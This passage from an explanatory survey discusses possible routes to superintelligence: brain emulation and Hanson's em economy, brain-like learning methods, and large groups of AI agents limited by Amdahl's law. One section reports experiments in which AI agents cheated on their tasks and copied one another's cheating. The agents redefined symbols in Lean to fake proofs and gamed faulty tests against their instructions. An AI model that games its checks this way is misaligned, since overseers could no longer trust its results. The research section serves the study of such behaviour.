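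Ryan Greenblatt, also replying to Patel, sees no deep difference between reinforcement learning and the way people learn at work. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust. AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples, but it is improving in both respects. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. If AI could learn as much as a person from each operation and each example, it should become vastly superhuman almost immediately. He concludes that AI will probably automate AI research before it learns that efficiently.

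AI could change the economy considerably before then. Patel thought that if progress had stopped in mid-2025, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz replied that even those models would have been transformational, because people would have reorganised work around what the models could do.

### The Goodhart Singularity

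In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that general superintelligence cannot develop inside a data centre, even if AI does all the AI research there. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Cut off from the world, AI would keep getting better at its own tests without becoming equally good at real work.

Reed starts from the premise that AI gets good at what it can practise. Companies build many of the practice tasks one by one. At Mechanize, which supplies such tasks, an engineer spends about a week on a set that fixes a single weakness. For most occupations, the internet holds advice about the work but no record of someone doing it. Reed compares training on this advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code people post online is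 the work itself.

He doubts that simulation can fill the gap. Automatic graders have accepted solutions to the programming benchmark SWE-bench, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected almost half of them. If graders go wrong even in programming, they are likely to do worse where success is harder to define. Some of the data also does not exist yet. For example, nobody knows exactly what customers will choose until somebody offers them the product.

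If Reed is right, AI will have to work throughout the economy before it surpasses people in most fields, and the public will see it coming. Organisations that hold records of practical work will have more bargaining power than they realise. AI companies might also take over whole industries to get the experience they need. Reed thinks regulators may therefore be paying too much attention to how companies use AI internally.

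The main objection is that an AI could leave the data centre knowing little about most jobs but able to learn them very quickly. Reed replies that researchers cannot tell which learning method is best without a varied set of real problems to test methods on. This reply is the weakest part of his case, because researchers could compare methods on unfamiliar games, invented languages or simulated machines, and the best one might also work on real jobs. Sutton's view that the world is too complex to simulate gives some reason to doubt this, but only a trial could show whether it would.

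The mathematical results of autumn 2026 came after Reed's essay but do not refute it, because proofs are easy to check. His argument concerns how soon AI can master other work. It does not imply that AI would stop at the human level once it had enough experience.

### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to come from a general learning method like the brain's. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers improve them.

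Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that a better learning method exists. The brain's outer layer, the cortex, has about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He expects that a language model trained on no grammatical text would never do this.

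His estimates for the new method are:

- **Computing power:** roughly one consumer gaming chip to train a human-level system
- **Research:** 0 to 30 person-years from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, compared with millions in *AI 2027*
- **Calendar time:** 0 to 2 years for the same step
- **Training time:** perhaps a couple of weeks to reach adult human level

Thirty person-years is two years' work for a team of fifteen. Byrnes thinks the step is so short because a brain-like system cannot easily get human knowledge by imitation. It would be unimpressive until it could work most things out for itself, and by then its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then make it more capable than people by adding neurons, running it faster and making copies. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be low, so intelligence would rise quickly without AI adding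 to the development effort. Self-improvement might shorten the last part of the process, but Byrnes does not think it would change the outcome.

Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to train a superintelligence, and monitoring large data centres would do little to stop them. Byrnes thinks the first one might appear before anyone had put an earlier version to practical use, so society would get none of the warning that Reed predicts. He therefore wants researchers to solve the safety problems while the method still looks unimportant.

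Byrnes considers the objection that someone would already have found such a powerful method. He compares the method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a $1 million prize. Claude has since helped to prove the hypothesis, so language models might also help to find the new learning method. This counts against another of Byrnes's claims, that language models will remain ordinary research tools like search engines. He replies that it hardly matters who finds the method, because what follows would be just as dangerous.

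A stronger objection is that inefficient versions would probably come first. If an early version needed 1,000 times as much computation as the brain, a company with a large data centre could run it long before anyone trained one on a gaming chip. Developers might also combine it with language models to get useful results sooner. Ability would then rise over several years as the method became more efficient. Byrnes asks what could hold back such a system once it was doing impressive work, and inefficiency is a plausible answer.

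A simple core idea can also take years to develop. The basic transformer design has been public since 2017, and thousands of people have worked on improving it. AlphaZero's few hours of training partly support Byrnes, but earlier Go programs had needed eight years to overcome a nine-stone handicap. We know from the brain that an efficient learning method is possible, but not how quickly people could perfect one.

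### The abstraction barrier

A system that learned from human ideas might never form fundamentally new ones. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, calls this hypothesis the abstraction barrier. Current models can combine human concepts in new ways, but on this view they cannot derive new basic concepts from raw data. If so, they might exceed people only in speed and memory.

Genewein and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on as much text as today's models, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

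No person has passed this test either. Between 1687, when Newton published his law of gravitation, and 1915, when Einstein completed general relativity, generations of scientists ran experiments with instruments Newton never had. A fairer test would give the model the astronomical observations available to Newton and ask only for the next step. It would still be hard to run, because too little text survives from that period to train a modern model.

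Evidence from existing systems is mixed. AlphaZero learned from its own games and found strategies that were new to expert players, so a computer can go beyond human ideas where the rules are fixed and known. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without neural networks that rediscovered known equations in physics and the life sciences from sparse, noisy measurements. But people had already chosen which quantities to measure, which is a large part of forming a scientific concept.

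The proofs AI systems produced in 2026 are harder to interpret. Those that combine known ideas do not test the hypothesis, and mathematicians cannot yet tell whether the Riemann proof contains new concepts.

This evidence makes a barrier more plausible for systems that mainly imitate people than for AI in general. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about models trained on the beliefs of earlier centuries, and conclude that AI needs to test its ideas against the world. Its progress would then depend on how fast experiments can be run. Genewein and colleagues add that even if no single system crossed the barrier, many fast human-level systems might still achieve far more together than people can.

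## Running human brains in software

Engineers might also reach human-level AI by copying a human brain, without working out how it learns. In whole brain emulation, they would scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a computer. A good enough copy would have the skills and memories of the original person. It could outperform people without any redesign, because software can run faster than a brain and in many copies at once.

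### What an emulation requires

After a workshop in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, scanning and computing, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap with three main steps:

1. Preserve a brain chemically, cut it into thin slices and image them all. Most participants thought the images would have to show details of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide.
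2. Use software to trace every neuron (nerve cell) through the images, find its connections to other neurons, and estimate how each part responds to signals.
3. Load this information into a model with rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, and run it with a simulated body and surroundings.

These rules describe only the brain's parts, but if the model updates every neuron correctly, the whole should behave like the original brain, even if nobody understands how neurons produce intelligence. Similarly, a programmer can write an emulator that runs an old video game by imitating the old machine's processor, without knowing how the game works. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that researchers would still need some understanding of brain function to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

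An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it had no such memory.

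Emulation assumes that details below some level can be ignored. Computer chips have such a level, because a program runs the same way whatever the individual electrons do, but turbulent fluids don't, because small swirls affect large ones. If brains are like turbulent fluids, emulation may be impossible. Most of the workshop's participants expected one of the three levels in the table to be enough. The dates are Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of when $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain, depending on whether prices followed the trend for supercomputers or for ordinary computers.

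| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Affordable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons' signals and connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| Also the electrical state of each part of a cell | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 or 2068 |
| Also the chemicals in each part | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2044 or 2087 |

They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the second level is enough.

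### Surpassing people without a redesign

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would get through a year of thought in under nine hours. The economist Robin Hanson, who explored the social consequences of emulation in *The Age of Em* (2016), expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a year of thought would cost about the same at any speed.

Copying an emulation that has already learned a job removes most of the cost of training, because every copy starts with the same skills. Employers can also choose whom to copy, and Hanson expects typical emulations to be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

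Together, these advantages could let emulations do a great deal of work. The high bar for superintelligence described earlier is the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years. For 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 person-years. 300 emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could put in the same amount of work in one year.

The same amount of work might not produce the same results, because none of the 300 would be cleverer than the person it was copied from, and laboratory experiments would still take as long as they do now. Hanson also expects minds to become inflexible after a few centuries of experience, so the team would have to start again from younger copies several times during the year.

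### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson calls an emulation an "em". He expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, because those scans would destroy the brain. Later scans would favour young people, who learn better. All the copies of one person would form a "clan", and most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans.

Ems in this economy earn little more than it costs to run them:

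1. A job pays more than the cost of the hardware for another em.
2. Someone makes another copy of a suitable em, which offers to do the job for less.
3. More copies follow as long as there is a profit to be made. Each extra worker adds less to output, an effect that Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also describes for AI in general, so wages keep falling.
4. Copying stops being worthwhile when wages roughly cover the cost of hardware, energy and cooling.

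Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within about a factor of four of that cost. Ems would be poor in this sense and might work 12 hours of each day they experience, but they need not go hungry or fall ill. "Spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that retire or end when the day is over, would do most of the work.

Firms are larger and better managed than today's, and compete more on cost than on novelty. They often copy whole teams, so colleagues who work well together never have to separate. Members of a clan trust one another more than identical twins do, and they borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain over wages as a group. Elections need new rules, because a candidate's supporters could copy themselves to gain votes. Hanson suggests weighting votes by the speed at which each em runs.

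Most ems live in a few dense, hot cities, where cooling pipes fill about half the space. They mostly work in virtual offices but still need to be close together. A signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to an em at 1,000 times human speed. Beyond that distance, conversation would start to lag.

In Hanson's scenario, the economy doubles every few weeks. Factories today can produce machines quickly but not workers. If they could produce both, growth would depend mainly on how long factories take to make as much equipment as they already contain. Hanson also extrapolates from history in *Brain emulation economies* (2015), an article for Angle Journal. He argues that growth became more than a hundred times faster when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Another such jump would have the economy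 doubling every month or faster, growing at least 4,096-fold in a year. By the same pattern, something else would replace the em era after only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

Ordinary people can no longer earn wages, because ems do their jobs for less than a person needs to live on. They live far from the em cities on income from investments. Humans' share of the world's wealth falls, but their total wealth rises quickly. Hanson compares people in this world to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill, and advises readers to own assets besides their ability to earn.

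### How much of this is economics

The wage argument follows from standard economics if copies are cheap and markets are competitive. Hanson assumes light regulation and accepts that governments could keep wages up by limiting copies. They would have to do so worldwide and monitor computer owners closely, because a few people willing to be copied without limit could fill most jobs. The same premises imply that training would become cheaper and that human income would shift from wages to investments.

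The growth rate is much more speculative. The historical pattern is based on only two transitions, and the other estimate assumes that mines, power stations and buildings can expand as fast as factories. A review on Econlib (2016) objects that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacks extraordinary evidence. Even if growth were much slower, however, competition between copies would still lower wages.

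Hanson's picture of em culture is also conjecture. He expects ems to be mostly married, religious and early risers because these traits are correlated with productivity today, but nobody knows whether that correlation would hold for copied minds.

Humans could retire comfortably only if ems respected their property. Another Econlib review calls it bizarre to describe such well-off people as "marginalized". But a month for a human investor would be about 83 years for a typical em, so human ownership would have to survive many generations of em politics. People with no investments would depend on charity or public support from the start.

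### Brain maps in 2026

The largest complete brain map so far is of a male fruit fly (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) describes the map, which covers 166,691 neurons in the brain and nerve cord. Researchers have mapped much less in larger animals, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

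| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Whole nervous system | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 167,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre (0.2% of the brain) | About 1 million |
| Human | About 100 billion | 1 cubic millimetre (0.00007% of the brain) | Small samples in patients |

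Even in the human fragment, people have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

Mapping has become much cheaper, mainly through faster microscopes and AI that traces neurons. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to around $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost about $10 trillion. For a whole mouse brain, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Newer AI has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for small volumes. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the total would be roughly half a billion dollars.

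In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a lack of computing power or of money for scanning was most likely to hold back large emulations. Computing power now looks like the smaller problem. The 8,000 terabytes in the first row of their table would fit in the memory of about 28,000 current AI chips, and the largest data centres hold far more chips than that. Moving data between the chips quickly enough would still be hard.

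The scarcest input is data on how living neurons behave. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly they affect each other or which chemicals change their activity. Researchers have to measure these in a living brain, and they have never recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Physical limits may make near-complete recording impossible in large brains. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to study small animals until researchers can predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and then apply what they learn to mammals. Nobody has yet shown that a way of making such predictions in flies would also work in humans.

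### Testing whether a copy works

Models based on the fly's wiring have correctly predicted some of the neural responses behind feeding and grooming. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms and looks for food. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the company's chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Two weeks later, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton made a virtual fly walk using the wiring of a roundworm. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* explains that both teams had used reinforcement learning to fit the wiring to the fly's body, and that this training can produce realistic walking from a network unrelated to flies. Eon's head of engineering agreed that its model was not a full copy of a fly.

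Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence of a successful emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a better test, in which researchers teach an animal something before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers it. Researchers could also switch off the same neurons in the animal and the model and compare the effects. The field has no agreed standard for judging whether an emulation has succeeded. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for one, so that companies cannot establish success just by announcing it.

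The record suggests progress will be slow. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate brain, but nobody has produced a validated emulation of one since. The online summary of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that faithful models of brains with under a million neurons may be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

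### Machine learning came first

Hanson's scenario assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That assumption now looks wrong. Language models have passed the best mathematicians at proving theorems, while the largest complete brain map is still a fly's. Unless AI progress stops soon, ems will enter an economy where machines already do much of the work.

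Emulations might also be too expensive to compete with other software. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the brain's lifetime computation, cited earlier, works out to a few hundred trillion operations per second. Even the least demanding emulation in the roadmap's table needs thousands of times more, because it imitates the brain's machinery as well as doing the brain's work. Hanson's wage argument would then count against ems, since employers would have little reason to copy a person when other software did the job for less.

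Hanson is still interested in emulation. Marginal Revolution's *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026) notes that he advises Eon Systems. According to the page for The Cognitive Revolution's interview *From Poetry to Programming*, he compares human brains with both language models and legacy software, meaning old programs that organisations still depend on. The comparison suggests one reason to keep pursuing emulation. Organisations often keep old programs running because rewriting them is too difficult, and some human abilities may be equally hard to rebuild from scratch. In the same interview, he discusses what AI would need before it could significantly change the economy.

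Others value emulations because they would think like people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether emulations could supply large amounts of trusted human thought while AI becomes superintelligent. They would have to arrive in time, and a wait of decades is much longer than Patel or Cotra expects superintelligence to take. AI might shorten the wait by tracing neurons and designing experiments, but superhuman AI would then probably arrive before the emulations. If machine learning stalls, emulation matters more as a route past the human level, because it needs neither a new learning method nor machines that can do AI research.

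## Large groups of human-level AI systems

A company with thousands of staff can design, certify and build an airliner, though no single person knows how, because the staff divide the work and know different things. A large group of AI systems could surpass people in the same way, even if each system were no more capable than one person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence. Running copies gets cheaper every year, so the main uncertainty is how much each extra copy adds. Experiments so far suggest that extra agents mostly save time, and that they make the results worse on some tasks.

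### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes superintelligence without a single mind in charge. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that researchers had based their picture of advanced AI on an idealised human decision-maker with one set of goals. He started instead from the tasks AI systems perform for people. A company that wants a better battery might use separate services, each with a limited job, to search the literature, propose materials, simulate them and plan the laboratory work, while its engineers choose among the results.

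As developers add services, the collection covers more of what people can do. It becomes fully general once it includes a service that can develop new services on request. In slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler writes that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Customers could still buy agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps), but EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him describing agents as one class of product "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress".

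In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo called these ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. One reason for doubt is that customers may prefer a single agent that can do a whole job to a set of services they have to combine themselves. AI companies have since built general models that can work as agents, which counts against Drexler's forecast, although firms often give each agent a narrow role.

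Drexler's scenario only partly fits the strict definition of a path without recursive self-improvement. He treats research and development, including AI research, as a set of tasks to automate. In his slides, automating AI research leads to "recursive technology improvement", which leads to comprehensive services. If AI services do most of the work of designing better AI services, that is recursive self-improvement, even though no single system redesigns itself. The scenario avoids it only if people keep directing AI research while services take over other work. A group of services could surpass people in many fields under those conditions, but Drexler expected automation to go further.

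### Automated companies, markets and central direction

Genewein and colleagues describe several forms that a superhuman group could take. One is a fully automated company, in which AI agents fill every role. Philosophers call an organisation a group agent if it has its own beliefs and goals, which may differ from its members'. A hiring committee can settle on a candidate who was nobody's first choice. An automated company could also take on problems too large for any one member, because each agent needs to keep only part of the problem in its working memory.

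Agents could also trade with one another in a market. Prices and auctions would direct work and computing power to the buyers who valued them most, without a central planner. Such a market might find solutions that none of its participants understood.

Alternatively, one AI director could manage many copies. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because people read and listen slowly. If 1,000 employees each write a 500-word report every week, a director who reads 250 words a minute needs about 33 hours to read them. Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, so an AI director could read every report and reply to each employee. Genewein and colleagues expect this to reduce the need for deep hierarchies.

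A company can also add AI researchers by copying them instead of recruiting people. Training a human researcher takes years, but the company could increase its number of AI researchers twentyfold within hours by reassigning chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Like copied emulations, copied agents start with everything the original has learned. The company can pause them when demand falls and restart them later, and it may be able to merge what they learn.

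Faster communication doesn't eliminate coordination overhead. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for 10 agents and about 50 million for 10,000. If every pair can communicate, messages can take up much of the group's computation. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes a structured design in which the number of links grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. If one of 10,000 agents coordinates all the others, there are only 9,999 links, but the coordinator may become a bottleneck.

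### Why 10,000 agents may be only 20 times faster

Some steps cannot start until others finish, and extra agents do not shorten these steps. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the resulting limit in 1967, and Electric's *Amdahl's Law for AI Agents* (2026) applies it to groups of AI agents:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (S + (1 − S)/N)

Adding agents does not speed up work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose a task takes one agent 100 days, five of them spent on sequential steps. If 10,000 agents split the other 95 days of work evenly, they finish that part in about 14 minutes, but the sequential steps still take five days. The group finishes about 20 times faster than one agent. A hundred agents would have finished in just under six days, so the other 9,900 save less than one day.

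| Share done in sequence | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times faster | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |

In a passage that Willison quotes, the Chinese AI company Moonshot says its Kimi K2.5 model can direct up to 100 sub-agents and finish complex tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. If all 100 were working and only sequential steps limited the speedup, those steps made up about 21% of the task, which is a rough estimate of *S*.

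Better tools can reduce the share of work that must be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over, and no number of extra engineers could do this in ten minutes. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Faster agents would also shorten the sequential steps that consist of thinking.

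Human review is another sequential step. The programmer Armin Ronacher told an interviewer that he runs fewer agents in parallel than he used to because "it's only so much my mind can review". Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, puts the limit at perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants governments to outlaw large swarms of agents working in parallel. Companies will get results sooner if they drop human review, which is one way people could lose influence over automated organisations.

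The high bar for superintelligence is doing ten years of a whole research field's work in about one year. Amdahl's law also makes this bar harder to reach by adding copies alone. Human research fields have already divided most of the work that can be divided among researchers, so an AI group has to complete the remaining sequential steps ten times faster. To do that, it needs faster agents or better methods more than extra copies.

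The law applies to one task at a time. A group with 10,000 unrelated problems can give one to each agent and lose almost no time to waiting, so large groups are better suited to clearing a backlog than to finishing a single project quickly.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Human groups gain from diversity as well as numbers. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A majority vote among 101 copies of a model with the same 60% accuracy would be no more accurate than a single copy if all the copies make the same errors.

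Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their answers vary with chance and with the instructions they receive. Statisticians have a formula for this case. If *N* equally reliable estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

1 ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The number of independent judges that a group of copies is equivalent to follows Amdahl's formula, with the correlation between copies in place of the sequential share. For example, 10,000 copies are equivalent to about 20 independent judges at a correlation of 0.05, and to two at a correlation of 0.5.

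Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of similar language models can gain from working together as a varied human group does. They note that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because developers instruct copies of one general model to play different roles. Most of the gains in these groups come from the copies working in parallel.

Developers could get more diversity by training specialist models or by mixing models from different companies. But copies of the same model can most directly share what they learn, and sharing makes them more alike. Their similarity matters less in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can pick out the one correct attempt.

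### Experiments with groups of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same overall computing budget. In some teams, the agents worked separately and their answers were combined. In others, they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The table lists the team designs from worst to best and shows how each one's average score differed from a single agent's.

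| Task | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Tasks at a computer's command line | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Teams of agents suited financial analysis because they could study regulatory filings, news and other sources at the same time, but they did not suit planning in Minecraft. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both facts were immediately available. The messages between them used computation that a single agent could have spent on the task.

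Even teams whose members never communicated had 58% overhead compared with a single agent, and teams that combined a coordinator with direct discussion had 515%. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where that agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If this pattern holds, groups will help less on familiar tasks as models improve, and will be most useful on problems still hard for one agent.

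A fixed budget is a demanding test for a team of agents, because each agent gets only a fraction of the computation. Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling*, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, considers what extra agents add when a company can afford more computation. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to do equally well, but took half the time. Using ten times as many agents had the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that pattern continued, 10,000 agents would achieve as much as one agent with 81 to 625 times as many tokens.

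These returns correspond to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7, where λ is the return to effort in Jones's model of research. Ord had hoped for a lower value, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

Naam (2026) is more sceptical in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He argues that extra agents add speed but do little to help a group solve harder problems, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He also points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This is weaker evidence about groups, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could produce the same result.

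Ord and Naam may both be right, because speed and difficulty are different measures. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) separates them in simulations of tasks whose steps depend on earlier steps, scoring each swarm on how many steps it finishes and, separately, on the best result it finds. Ten agents will usually explore more of a field than one, but the best result may require a long chain of steps that no group can shorten.

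Large software projects show a similar gap between quantity and quality. The software company Cursor had a swarm of AI agents build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software".

Results may improve as models learn to organise themselves. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), the management researcher Ethan Mollick writes that AI can learn to organise work too, and that he was wrong to expect that people would need to design organisations of agents carefully, much as they build companies. Kim and colleagues tested 2025 models in designs that people had fixed in advance, so their figures may understate what newer groups can do.

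OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is the best evidence that a group of agents can outperform experts, but it offers little evidence of how far a group can exceed its members when each is only at human level. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of continuous work. However, the company's October results took only about three hours of computing each, so its models could already solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, even without so many agents.

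The experiments above each end when one task is done, so they do not show whether a large AI group could run a research programme for several years, develop specialists and notice when an early assumption was wrong. To test that directly, researchers would have to give the same long project to such a group, a single agent with the same budget, and a human organisation.

### How cheating spreads between agents

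Agents that build on one another's work can also copy its flaws. In an experiment, Google DeepMind instructed 100 agents to prove mathematical statements in Lean without cheating. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick and reused it.

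The group had solved 37 problems honestly, and this trick helped it "solve" the other 34 in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they could not remove the proofs.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how reward hacking spreads among AI agents, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

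Part of this jump came from a sentence telling teams that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence and no example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. A cleaner comparison includes the sentence in both conditions. Adding one accepted cheat then raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model and from 9% to 86% in an older one, GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

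Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that accepting a cheat acts as permission, and that the record also shows agents a method that works, which remains visible even when the cheat is rejected.

Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. No agent cheated on the networks' second problem.

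Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Evidence from real incidents is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits other agents had posted on a message board. The agents using the exploits probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

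These findings matter for collective ability because a group's output is only as reliable as the work its members reuse. In Vaid's smaller teams, warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about one the system had accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before then. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not yet tested this.

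## AI as a normal technology

Someone has to check the work of AI agents before other people rely on it, and checking takes time however fast the agents are. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think delays of this kind will determine how quickly AI changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they forecast that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades, even if it becomes far more capable.

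Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that they would ideally have called their essay "AI as Technology". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that they seem to expect something like AGI within a few decades, which few people would call normal. But their thesis is mainly about how long society takes to respond to capable AI, so it could hold even if AI surpasses people in many fields.

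### Four stages of technological change

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process of use spreading and society adapting. The table draws on slides that Narayanan prepared for the World Bank.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
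|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmark scores | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Unreliable results and safety testing |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn new tools and change habits |
| Diffusion | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms and changing laws and norms |

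Success at one stage may not carry over to the next. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

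Products for risky work also take longer to improve. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies had to expand testing on real roads gradually. Workers also have a lot of unwritten knowledge, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

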